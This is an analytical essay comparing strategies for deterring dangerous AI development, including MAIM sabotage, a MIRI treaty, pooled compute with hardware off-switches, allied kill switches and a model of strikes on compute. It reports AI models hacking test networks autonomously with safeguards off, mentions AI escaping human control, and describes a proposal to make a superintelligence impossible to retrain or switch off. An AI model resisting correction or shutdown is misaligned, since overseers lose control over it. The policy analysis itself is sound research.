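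Unlike Mazarr, who wants both countries to feel secure, they describe a way for the United States to keep decisive victory possible. They suggest Washington may not want to give up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. China's leaders would presumably see that ambition as what MAIM is meant to prevent.

The threatened retaliation would have to be severe, because an equal exchange might not deter a country that was losing the race. Mueller compares such a country to a chess player willing to give up a rook for the opponent's queen. If China expected to lose, it might gladly sacrifice several of its own data centers to destroy the leading American one. But a threat of massive retaliation is less believable against sabotage than against missiles. The United States would find it hard to convince anyone that it would start a major war over a corrupted training run,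 especially if it could not be sure who had corrupted it.

A rival might find it hard to tell this strategy from Mazarr's. Both would involve dispersed data centers, stronger defenses and some concealment. Mazarr would add pledges and openness, but a government under pressure could easily adopt the defenses and put off the rest.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a race between opaque, heavily hardened AI projects would lead to panic and uncontrolled escalation. A government that cannot see into a rival's project has to guess how advanced it is, and one that fears domination will probably guess high. If it also can't interfere quietly, it has fewer ways to act on that fear short of war. This is why *Superintelligence Strategy* treats the vulnerability of AI projects as useful.

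That is a strong reply to the strategy of hardening, secrecy and retaliation, but it applies less well to Resilient Equilibrium, which combines protection with transparency, and to measures such as backup power or the ability to trace cyberattacks, which do not hide anything. Mueller argues that most steps to protect an AI industry add little offensive power and so need not alarm a rival. This is true of ordinary military power, but it would do little to reassure a rival that regards the AI itself as the coming weapon.

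### How quickly could a lead become dangerous?

Most of these disagreements stem from different assumptions about how fast AI will advance. Mazarr thinks progress will be gradual enough for a country to respond as it happens. Hendrycks and Khoja think an intelligence recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage."

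The reader who defended MAIM in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay granted that anyone would have less reason to attack if the capability gap between two countries were certain to stay small throughout. Mazarr and the commenter largely agree on this, but they expect the gap to develop differently.

Rendall and colleagues cite evidence that fast progress is at least a reasonable expectation. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI surpassing humans at most tasks. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider a century's worth of progress in a decade likely if nobody agrees to slow down. These are forecasts, and nobody has observed full recursive self-improvement, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents now play a crucial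 part in building AI, which they think may be an early stage of it. Mueller's chapter assumed in 2025 that AGI would not appear before the 2030s, which now looks less safe to assume, and that it would take more than a few years to spread through economies and armed forces.

The second half matters more for the case against sabotage. Even if AI systems made discoveries very quickly, people or robots would still have to build the resulting weapons, and armed forces would have to learn to use them. Fearon expects such delays almost everywhere, which could give a rival time to copy the technology or find a countermeasure. These delays would help least against cyberweapons, which need no factory, and against an AI that escaped human control.

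MAIM depends on a recursion being fast enough to produce a frightening lead but slow enough for rivals to notice and interrupt it. Hendrycks and Khoja think it will meet both conditions, because most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Much slower progress would favor Mazarr's argument, since a country that fell behind would have time to recover. David Abecassis, a MIRI researcher, thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks. Rivals would then probably have no time to sabotage it, and countries that had relied on resilience would have no time to adapt.

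## The case for earlier limits enforced by many states

A third group of writers wants governments to agree on limits well short of superintelligence and enforce them together, so that nobody has to detect recursive self-improvement while it is happening. They accept that enforcement could require sanctions, sabotage or even military force. They object that MAIM leaves each frightened rival to judge for itself, late in the race, whether the other has gone too far.

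The position is older than MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, called in TIME for an international moratorium on frontier AI development and wrote that its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." David Abecassis opens *Refining MAIM*, his critique for MIRI, with that article. He points out that the article's main assumption is that governments can observe some earlier stage of AI progress and prevent smarter-than-human AI by stopping projects there.

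### Moving the red line to chips and data centers

Hendrycks has suggested an intelligence recursion as an example of a red line. Abecassis replies that this is about as late as a government could react. The AI systems that a company uses to write ordinary software might soon be able to invent a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. Nuclear experts call a rapid move from permitted work to a weapon "breakout", and in AI it could take very little time.

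Moving the limit slightly earlier, to models that could automate AI research but have not yet done so, would not help much. Abilities at the frontier tend to improve together, so a company that tries to make a model better at programming will probably also make it better at AI research. Abecassis adds that developers cannot reliably predict how good a model will be, and that they can make it considerably more capable after training. A limit meant only for the dangerous abilities would therefore end up applying to frontier AI as a whole.

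Abecassis accepts this and proposes to deter frontier development altogether. The red line could be advanced chip fabrication, or the concentration of compute in data centers large enough for frontier work. Nobody can currently build a frontier model without crossing it, which meets the first of his seven conditions for successful deterrence. A foreign government can also monitor a chip factory or a large data center more easily than it can judge what a model can do.

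Companies crossed this line years ago, so a government that adopted Abecassis's proposal would be telling its rival to idle, dismantle or open up existing facilities that cost billions of dollars. Strategists call this compellence, and they generally think it is harder than deterrence because the other side has to back down in public instead of quietly doing nothing. The line would also have to move as better algorithms let developers achieve more with the same chips.

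Abecassis acknowledges the main drawback, a delay to some of the other benefits of advanced AI. He and three MIRI colleagues later drafted a full treaty along these lines, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which would let people keep using today's safe AI applications. People would therefore lose only future improvements, such as a drug that a more capable model might have helped discover. Scher and colleagues count these forgone capabilities among their treaty's drawbacks.

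Whether earlier limits are worth the lost benefits depends mostly on how likely one thinks a disaster is. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, and on that view a few delayed medicines are a small sacrifice. Mazarr, who expects slow and uneven progress, would see a large and certain loss with little benefit. Earlier limits also give up a freedom that Hendrycks and colleagues hoped to keep, since under MAIM countries could go on improving AI as long as nobody made a bid for dominance.

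### A treaty between rivals

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts the scale of AI training and bans dangerous AI research. Much of the treaty concerns verification, because the members would not trust one another. Under an article on "Protective Actions", the coalition would first impose sanctions on states that continued the restricted training or research. It could then move to narrowly aimed cyber and military operations, with force as a last resort.

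Some of these operations could look exactly like a maiming attack. But the attackers would be enforcing a published limit that they also obeyed, and they could have inspection records to show other governments. Under MAIM, by contrast, a state might attack a rival's data center while racing ahead with AI development in its own.

MIRI's *The Coalition* compares the treaty to wartime alliances between enemies to explain why the two countries would agree to it. The Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a decade of civil war to fight Japan, and the United States and Iran fought on the same side in Iraq against the Islamic State. By this reasoning, states would cooperate again if they thought superintelligence was at least as serious a threat as the Nazis were.

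These examples show that hatred need not prevent cooperation. They are weaker evidence that partners would restrain themselves, because in each case they were fighting a common enemy that was already killing people. The danger from AI comes from projects that the main partners own and expect to profit from. The Chinese alliance also fell back into civil war after Japan lost, so a treaty that had to last for decades would need a more durable basis. When MIRI published the draft in November 2025, it acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

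### A coalition that starts without the superpowers

Another proposal from late 2025 is meant to get around the lack of political will. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* describes a binding agreement that countries other than the United States and China could start on their own. The agreement would work alongside a verification system such as the one in MIRI's treaty and pressure other states to accept that system.

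*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, an earlier work on the same theme, presents the case for acting. It argues that middle powers have little chance of winning a race to superintelligence and cannot individually make a superpower stop. Their remaining option is a strategy it calls "Vassal's Wager," in which a country allies itself with one superpower and hopes for the best. This succeeds only if the superpower wins the race, keeps control of its AI, avoids a ruinous war and then respects the sovereignty of an ally it no longer needs.

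The proposal does not list founding members. The agreement would take effect once its signatories represented at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. Waiting for this threshold would spare early signatories from confronting a superpower while the group was still weak.

To meet the population requirement, the coalition would need India, or several other very populous countries such as Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. The European Union, Britain and Japan together produce roughly a quarter of the world's output but have only about 8% of its people. Neither population nor output measures a coalition's power over AI. The Netherlands makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. A much smaller group that included both could do more to slow an American or Chinese project than a larger group without them.

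Members would first stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and restrict imports of those countries' AI services. The chemical weapons and nuclear nonproliferation treaties provide some precedent for such trade controls. If an outside country then pursued more dangerous research without submitting to verification, the penalties would rise in steps, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. The agreement would set the red lines and the response to each breach in advance, which would make the penalties predictable. All members would respond together, which would spread any retaliation across the group.

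The last measure is a right of self-defense. Members would recognize extremely dangerous AI research as an imminent threat "tantamount to an armed attack," so in extreme cases they could claim a right to use force before anyone had attacked them. The wording is meant to fit AI research into existing law, since the United Nations Charter recognizes self-defense against armed attack. But a treaty binds only the countries that join it. A non-member whose data center was bombed would regard the bombing as an act of war, even if the members had promised not to condemn one another for it.

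Supporters assume that a lead in automated AI research would only grow. If so, a coalition cannot safely wait and see. Economic pressure may also work only while the leaders are unsure of success because, according to the proposal, a superpower that thought superintelligence was within reach might accept "staggering temporary costs" for a chance at total victory. Sanctions would therefore be least effective when superintelligence seemed close, which is when the coalition would most need them.

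Supporters hope it will not come to that, because each new member would make the coalition's market larger and staying outside it more expensive. Eventually one superpower might join to isolate the other, and the last holdouts would have little choice but to follow. But each departure would have the opposite effect, and the United States could encourage departures by approaching members one at a time, offering some privileged access to AI and threatening to withdraw military protection from others. A government that joined because it feared human extinction might resist, but one that joined to gain bargaining power would have good reason to accept the offer. Heavy penalties for leaving might keep such a government in, but they would also make it warier of joining.

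### Pooling compute, with two ways to stop it

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, keeps MAIM's threat of sabotage but changes what the threat protects. Countries would move most of the world's frontier compute into one or a few supervised sites under a new International Organization Controlling Compute Resources. Research using more than a certain amount of compute could take place only there, and the threshold would fall as algorithms became more efficient. The organization would develop safe AI, work on defenses against its misuse and share the resulting technology. Over time, members would regain more of the computing capacity for approved and monitored uses, under quotas that could reflect population and need.

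The model is the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of recent enemies under a common executive. Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, announced the plan in May 1950, and its institutions were working by the summer of 1952, so governments can pool important industries quickly. But the founders were six western European neighbors under American protection, and the Soviet Union was not among them.

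If a member misused AI or refused an inspection, the organization could cut off that member's access first to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power in general. Harsher penalties would require votes from more members.

Member states would also hold powers independent of the organization. A minority of members, perhaps at least 30%, could trigger remote off-switches on the computing equipment. In extreme cases, a single state could fire missiles at a facility, which would be far from any city. Members could also vote to pause AI development against the organization's wishes.

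The author wants two independent means of enforcement because either could fail. An organization that controlled most of the world's advanced AI would be well worth capturing, and if a government, a faction or its own leadership did so, outsiders would need a way to shut it down. Its members might also block it from acting, as Russia did when it vetoed UN Security Council action over Syria's chemical weapons. And a country could seize the machines on its territory. Denying it access to models would then achieve little, but an off-switch in the hardware or a missile could still work.

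The 30% threshold is a compromise. If most members had to agree to a shutdown, a large bloc could protect a dangerous project by refusing to vote against it. If one or two members could order a shutdown, any government with a grievance could switch off everyone's AI. Even at 30%, a bloc could threaten a shutdown to win a dispute over quotas or trade. The off-switches would also attract hackers.

Members would also have unequal power. Any member could vote, but only a few have missiles that could reach a data center on another continent, so the countries that are already strongest would hold the final safeguard against the organization.

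In 1946 the United States proposed a similar arrangement for atomic energy, in which an international authority would take over the most dangerous nuclear activities and no great power could veto penalties. The Soviet Union refused to accept inspection and control while the United States still had its bombs. Rendall and colleagues think proposals for international control of AI face the same kinds of obstacles that defeated that plan. An American government with a lead in AI would have to give up more than it would have in 1946, because private companies have built their businesses on the technology and millions of people use it.

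Under this strategy, France, Britain and other European countries would apply pressure by forming an initial group, making their nuclear forces harder to destroy, and announcing in advance that they might intervene if anyone automated AI research outside a cooperative system. They would leave the exact thresholds vague and address the warning to everyone, including the United States. The author is unsure whether this would do more good than harm. European governments depend on American forces for much of their defense, so it is hard to imagine them making such a threat unless they already saw American AI as a danger to their survival.

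### Kill switches to secure a promise

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, published a plan by Tom Davidson that would give allies some of the same destructive power for a different purpose. Davidson, who also posted the plan in *Tom Davidson's Shortform*, expects American companies to develop superintelligence and wants countries such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan not to become dependent on the United States.

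These countries have leverage because they supply chips and chipmaking equipment, and Washington needs their help to stay ahead of China. Davidson suggests that they keep supplying the United States in return for continued access to its best AI, on the same commercial terms as American companies and with comparable access for their armed forces. If Washington refused, they should be ready to turn to China.

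Once the United States had superintelligence, it might no longer need its allies and could break the deal. Davidson therefore suggests, crediting the AI Futures Project, that allies demand kill switches on American data centers before that point. If Washington withdrew access, the allies could destroy the data centers. A variation would put the data centers somewhere easy to attack, such as space. He presents this as a late-stage measure, for when governments have fully grasped the stakes.

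A kill switch would let the allies punish the United States for breaking its promises about superintelligence without matching American military power. But using it would also destroy the AI that the allies wanted access to, and they would then face an angry United States that still had the world's strongest conventional forces. Washington might therefore doubt that they would use it. It could also use its new AI to find and disable the switch before breaking the deal.

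Davidson's plan would also affect the race differently from the others. Much of it involves helping the United States stay ahead of China, although he does want middle powers to ask for a slowdown if the United States seems headed for total dominance. He acknowledges that alerting middle powers to superintelligence could make it arrive sooner. Allied kill switches would do little to reassure China, because the allies would have no obligation to use them on its behalf.

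As a backup, Davidson wants a rule much like the one in the IAPS review, under which American superintelligence would refuse to help crush other countries. He recognizes that for the rule to bind, the American government must be unable to retrain, replace or switch off the AI, which means permanently giving the AI a great deal of political and military power. Allies would then have to verify that nobody in the United States could take that power back. A kill switch is cruder, but a government can understand it.

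### What governments had agreed by December 2026

None of the main official initiatives under way in early December 2026 provides for sabotage or force against a dangerous AI project. Governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other of accidents, and Britain is asking them to endorse some principles.

The United States and China took the most concrete step at a White House meeting in September, when they set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The American name for the talks, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue," is misleading because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The Chinese version of the agreement uses only "AI," according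 to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which also explains Trump's usage.

Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. After the meeting, Bessent said the two sides had also agreed on the principle that humans should be involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government had explained how this would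 work.

An incident channel could be useful under any of the proposals. If a training run failed without a clear cause, a quick call might stop one government from blaming the other, or at least give the other a chance to deny responsibility. But the channel does not limit which AI systems either country may build, and the two governments have not announced any penalty for building them.

Britain's plan covers more countries. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

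- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The announcement describes no limit on chips or training, no sanctions and no right of self-defense. "Step in" refers to people correcting an AI system, and nothing in the text suggests that one state may act against another. Independent checks could become a basis for enforcement if governments later agreed on what inspectors should forbid. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

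Burnham hopes that leaders will sign the compact at a summit in November 2027. That may be late, given his own account of the danger. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI able to build better AI without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months." The United States and China, the countries that matter most, both belong to the G20, but the compact would reach both only if Trump changed his mind. In September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

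## Whether sabotage would stop a project or only delay it

MAIM, MIRI's treaty and the plan for pooled compute all rely at some point on disabling an AI project by force. None of them would work as intended if a determined government could repair the damage in a few months and carry on.

The other disputes about MAIM depend heavily on whether sabotage would stop a project or only delay it. If one small attack could end a rival's bid for superintelligence, a government's threat to carry it out would be fairly easy to believe. If stopping the rival required a long campaign against dozens of sites inside a nuclear-armed country, few leaders would order it, and the rival would know that.

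Deterrence also requires the threatened harm to outweigh what a state could gain by continuing. David Abecassis of MIRI doubts that a delay alone could outweigh the chance of dominating the world, since a government set back two years would still expect to finish. If he is right, MAIM would have to rely on the most severe step of its escalation ladder.

### A model of strikes on compute

One researcher, mentored by Oscar Delaney, has built a quantitative model of how far physical attacks on compute would set back the United States and China. Abecassis and Adam Khoja, who disagree about MAIM, both gave feedback on the work.

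The model measures the delay in reaching a given level of "effective compute," which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a better algorithm gets the same performance from half the computation, effective compute doubles on the same chips. The target levels correspond to a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence, two milestones used by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

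The other inputs are forecasts and estimates. Growth in the world's supply of AI chips comes from Romeo Dean's compute forecast, and the distribution of chips among large data centers comes from data by the research group Epoch AI. China starts with about 14% of the world's AI compute. The researcher lowers this to 9% by the date of the attack, assuming that the United States will partly close off the imports, smuggling and remote access China relies on. Developers need chips to test new ideas, so the researcher uses a model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how quickly algorithms improve as compute grows.

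The researcher removes some of a country's compute, recalculates its progress and compares the new dates with the old ones. The attacks fall into three groups:

- Minimal strikes hit either the largest data centers or the chip supply chain.
- Medium strikes hit both at once.
- Maximal strikes continue after the first attack. The attacker destroys 90% of existing compute and then 90% of whatever the defender adds each month.

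Destroying 50% to 90% of present-day compute changes the timeline very little, because on current trends each year's new chips provide more computing power than the previous year's. The maximum delay from attacking the supply chain is nearly ten times as long, but such attacks work mainly in the early stages. By the time anyone has clear evidence of dangerously powerful AI, the defender has probably installed most of the chips it needs, which gives an attacker a reason to strike early.

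Medium strikes remain effective for longer but add little to the peak delay. Maximal strikes work best. Compute has diminishing returns in research, so each further loss of chips slows a developer more when it has already lost most of them.

No modeled attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years. Overall, the researcher estimates that physical attacks on compute would cause a delay of roughly one to five years, and concludes that relying on them to hold off superintelligence indefinitely would be very risky.

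Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM only as a temporary measure until states reach an arrangement they can verify, so a delay of a few years might still be enough.

### Why future chips matter more than existing ones

An example shows how an attack can destroy nearly all of a country's compute and still achieve little. The numbers are invented and do not come from the strike model. Suppose a country has one unit of compute today, its stock triples every year, and it needs three units to build superintelligence. Without an attack, it would have 3ᵗ units after t years and reach its target in one year.

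Now suppose an attacker destroys 90% of today's stock but new chips keep arriving on schedule. The country is always 0.9 units short of where it would have been, so it reaches the target when 3ᵗ − 0.9 = 3. Then 3ᵗ = 3.9, and t = log 3.9 ÷ log 3, or about 1.24 years. The attack delays the country by about three months.

If the attacker also cuts all future deliveries by 90%, the country always has only a tenth of what it would have had. It reaches the target when 0.1 × 3ᵗ = 3, so 3ᵗ = 30 and t is about 3.10 years, a delay of about 2.1 years.

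| Attack | Compute after t years | Time to reach 3 units | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3ᵗ | 1 year | none |
| Destroy 90% of today's stock | 3ᵗ − 0.9 | 1.24 years | about 3 months |
| Cut future deliveries by 90% | 1 + 0.1 × (3ᵗ − 1) | 2.77 years | about 1.8 years |
| Both | 0.1 × 3ᵗ | 3.10 years | about 2.1 years |

At this stage, nearly all of the delay comes from the lost deliveries. Destroying the existing stock matters more when the country is closer to its goal. If it needed only 1.2 units, it would be about two months away, and cutting deliveries alone would delay it by about ten months instead of 1.8 years. Destroying the stock as well would still delay it by 2.1 years. Medium strikes in the strike model likewise cause longer delays than attacks on the supply chain, because once most of the necessary chips are in place, an attacker has to destroy them to cause a long delay.

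The short delay in the example also depends on rapid growth. Suppose compute grew by only 30% a year and the country needed 1.3 units, so it was again one year from its goal. Destroying 90% of the stock would then delay the project by about two years instead of three months. The researcher expects limits on power and chip production to slow the buildout eventually, and data centers would become better targets if that happened before superintelligence arrived. But the example leaves out improvements in algorithms, which would shorten all these delays.

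### Pooling the surviving chips

A government under attack could also make better use of its remaining compute. In the strike model, the government can take control of 90% of the country's surviving compute and 90% of all later additions, and give it all to the leading developer. That developer then stops serving customers, which in the model could otherwise take up to 37% of its best compute, and uses all its compute for research.

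Giving most of a country's surviving chips to one company would help a sabotaged project a great deal, because no single company has more than a modest share of the country's chips to begin with. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15%, OpenAI's at 5–10% and DeepSeek's at barely 1%. It also gives China 15% and the United States five times as much, or about 75%. If an attack destroyed 90% of the American chips, the rest would amount to 7.5% of the original world total. If OpenAI then received 90% of those, it would have 6.75%, about as much compute as it had before the attack.

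In the model, pooling compute nearly cancels out the effect of a medium strike. After a weaker attack on the supply chain alone, the leading developer could have more compute than it would have had without the attack. The researcher warns that if China blockaded Taiwan to cut off the supply of Taiwan's chips, it could frighten Washington into helping the leading American developer.

A government would struggle to use 90% of the country's surviving chips for one project. The chips would be in different buildings and belong to different companies, and many would not be designed to work together. Hospitals, banks and the armed forces would also want to keep theirs.

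Pooling also can't offset the damage if the government had already done it before the attack. Suppose Washington had given one developer 90% of American compute. Using the same figures, an attack would cut that developer's share of the world total from 67.5% to 6.75%, with no reserve left to seize. The researcher thinks this could easily happen, because the fears that might lead a country to attack would also push its rival toward nationalization. A country that had concentrated its compute would reach superintelligence sooner but have more to lose from an attack.

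### What the model leaves out

The model may understate what an attacker could achieve, for two reasons. First, it covers only attacks on compute. Cyberattacks on training, the loss of key researchers or damage to the power supply could add to the delay. Second, it assumes that the defender spends as much as it needs to keep building. Investors and insurers would be reluctant to put billions of dollars into data centers that an enemy had just shown it could destroy. Governments might pay instead, but probably not immediately.

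It also favors the attacker by assuming a given percentage of compute is destroyed, without accounting for the chance that the strikes fail. The researcher expects a serious attempt to involve several dozen sites, some with multiple buildings, and thinks destroying them would be enormously difficult against a nuclear-armed equal.

The difficulty would be greater for China, which would have more sites to hit and a military less able to operate far from home. China also depends on imported chips, so an attack on the American supply chain would set back its own data centers. If the United States then retaliated in kind, China could end up further behind than before. This is a problem for MAIM because, in the case its critics discuss most, China is the country that needs to threaten an attack.

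The estimates of delay also depend on how quickly algorithms improve after an attack. The researcher assumes that AI will increasingly automate AI research. If this happens more slowly than the AI Futures Project expects, replacing the lost chips would matter more and the delays would be longer. No one has data on how a frontier developer would recover from losing most of its computers, so the three-year figure is only a rough guide.

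### Restarting after sabotage

Covert sabotage would be less provocative than a missile strike, but Abecassis doubts that it could stop a project. Developers closely track a model's performance and save copies of it during training. If someone corrupts the training, the developer can go back to the last good copy. A company that took two weeks to notice the damage would lose those two weeks and whatever time it spent finding the cause.

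He thinks sabotage of the hardware would also be incomplete. Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips vary in design, and several companies may operate the ones a project uses, so a single attack would be unlikely to reach them all. Operators could also switch off the power once they noticed the attack.

Abecassis has watched players try sabotage in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which people play governments and other actors in a crisis over AI. The American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. He has yet to see a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development.

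This evidence is informal, and Abecassis calls it a "limited sample." He does not say how many games he saw or how the organizers decided what damage each attack did. If the rules or the referee treated sabotage as a temporary setback, the players could hardly have discovered that it might stop a project for good. The games are better evidence of what people might do after an attack. Players who lost time to sabotage generally chose to continue, and real governments might do the same, although they would face consequences that players do not.

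Repeated attacks might achieve what a single attack could not. If they cut a project's speed by a quarter throughout, two years of work would take 32 months. Barnett and Scher list the viability of repeated sabotage as an open question. They suggest that if frontier AI continues to need large training runs, these could be relatively easy to disrupt, but that governments may be too slow to develop the methods.

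A developer would also learn from repeated attacks. Each cyberattack it discovers reveals a weakness it can fix, and after a few serious incidents it would probably isolate its most important computers and screen its staff more carefully. *Against racing to AGI* adds that AI could improve surveillance enough to make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible.

### Cheaper hacking

Recent progress in AI has made at least the first step of a cyberattack much easier. On December 1, 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, without human help. AISI had not planted a way in for them to find, though it had done so in an easier test that an AI model first completed in April.

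Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra hacked an imaginary company's network in 12 out of 12 attempts, and the slightly older GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in these tests. The company does sensitive commercial research, so it resembles an AI developer more closely than most hacking targets do.

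The successful runs were also cheap. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both figures are more than 60% lower than the older GPT-6 Astra's 42.6 hours and $429.

Powerful intelligence agencies have long been able to break into well-protected companies, but cheaper AI would let them attempt many more break-ins and try again whenever a developer shut them out. It could also give weaker states new abilities. AISI has found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have narrowed their gap with frontier models in hacking skill since 2025, when they were six to ten months behind. It cautions that this does not show whether they will match the most recent advances.

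But AISI's latest test left out much of what makes sabotage difficult. The network had automated security controls but no team watching for and responding to intruders. According to Thesis9, a setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users. The results therefore do not show whether an AI could stay hidden inside a working laboratory for months, as a covert sabotage campaign would probably require.

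AISI also tested the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off. This matters much more for judging what ordinary users could do than what governments could do, since a state with its own advanced model could leave the safeguards out.

A separate evaluation suggests that AI models may still be unable to breach the best-protected targets. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the AI security company Irregular describes tests it ran on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges that Irregular rated Hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, Elite.

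AI helps defenders too. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that AI allows flaws to be "found and fixed faster than ever." Large technology companies were correcting hundreds of flaws in a single update. A leading AI developer has an extra advantage because it can search its own systems with its newest model before anyone else can use that model.

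For now, attackers may benefit more. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the same agency, warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). When Chismon wrote in September, experts had not seen attacks increase as quickly as software fixes. By late November, the agency had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, though these used familiar weaknesses and mostly threatened organizations that had neglected basic security (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

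This evidence makes frequent cyberattacks on AI projects more plausible than they were when Hendrycks and colleagues proposed MAIM, but it gives little indication of how long the damage would last. A breach alone does not stop a developer from restoring a saved copy, so frequent attacks would end a project only if attackers could keep disrupting the work faster than the developer recovered.

### What a delay could still achieve

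Defenders of MAIM can accept most of this and reply that sabotage does not have to be permanent to affect a government's choices. Delaney's forecast in the IAPS review required a delay of only six months. Several of the attacks in the strike model would delay a project at least that long, though none would stop it permanently.

Six months could matter a great deal in a close race. If the United States led China by half a year and sabotage delayed it by a full year, China would move ahead unless it suffered similar damage. An American government that expected this would have less reason to race. If the two countries delayed each other equally, neither would gain on the other, but both would slow down. That would suit people who want more time to make AI safe, and *Against racing to AGI* counts this slowdown among the attractions of deterrence.

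Protection takes time as well as money. The IAPS review accepts that the United States might be able to continue its project in hardened underground data centers or by spreading training across many sites, but China could catch up while the United States made the change. Sabotage could also leave doubts about whether a finished model was safe to use. If China claimed to have tampered with an American system, the US armed forces might hesitate to rely on it even if the claim was false. That would be a serious problem for a government that wanted superintelligence mainly for military power.

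Abecassis concedes that risk-averse leaders might hold back if they thought sabotage was likely enough to cost them a huge investment, even when the prize seemed worth the gamble. Delaney goes further and suggests that if the United States expected China to attack and expected to back down afterward, its best choice might be not to race, or at least not to race visibly. Racing in secret is a problem for MAIM, because a government that hides its project has not been deterred.

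An attacker might also find it hard to use the extra time well. The researcher who built the strike model points out that a country whose data centers have just been bombed will see the attacker as an immediate threat. It would probably move its best AI projects into protected facilities under military control and concentrate on weapons that could prevent another attack. Scientists would have a few more years to work on AI safety, but the two governments would be much less likely to cooperate on it. A delay caused by quiet cyberattacks, or by the mere expectation of them, might do less harm.

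How much a delay deters a government therefore depends on what it thinks will happen if it gives up. If it sees superintelligence as valuable but optional, it might well decide that an expensive race with frequent setbacks is not worth running. If it expects to be conquered if it comes second, it would probably keep going through several years of sabotage, and the case for MAIM rests on the assumption that governments will believe something close to this.

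The strike model's author does not reject deterrence on these grounds. Cyberattacks or economic sanctions might still discourage a government from automating AI research, with much less risk than missile strikes. But no one has yet produced comparable estimates of the delay these measures would cause.

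## Whether a state could know when to act and be believed

A government that can cripple a rival's AI project still has to recognize when to do it, and the rival has to believe that it would. These are separate problems. Even with superb spies, a government may not dare to attack, and one that is ready to attack may learn too late that its rival is close to superintelligence.

In his critique for MIRI, David Abecassis draws on earlier work by Mazarr and others to list seven conditions for successful deterrence:

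1. The rival has to cross the red line to get what it wants.
2. The threatening state can monitor the line.
3. It can explain clearly where the line is.
4. The rival believes that the state is able to carry out its threat.
5. The rival believes that it has the will to do so.
6. The threatened harm outweighs the rival's possible gains.
7. The rival takes costs and benefits into account.

The limits of physical sabotage mainly affect a state's ability to carry out an attack and how much harm the attack does. Even if every attack worked perfectly, the state would still face the problems of finding a red line and showing that it is willing to enforce it.

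Abecassis contrasts MAIM with deterrence over Taiwan. China could hardly seize the island without a large-scale attack, and nobody would doubt that such an attack had begun. The United States deliberately leaves its response uncertain, but the trigger is obvious. Abecassis considers the lack of such a trigger MAIM's main flaw.

### Crossing a line in small steps

Hendrycks's example of a red line is thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. A government could easily explain that line to a rival, but it would struggle to tell when the rival had crossed it, because a developer can approach full automation in small steps. AI might first write the code for experiments, then choose which experiments to run, then interpret the results, and finally decide what kind of model to build next.

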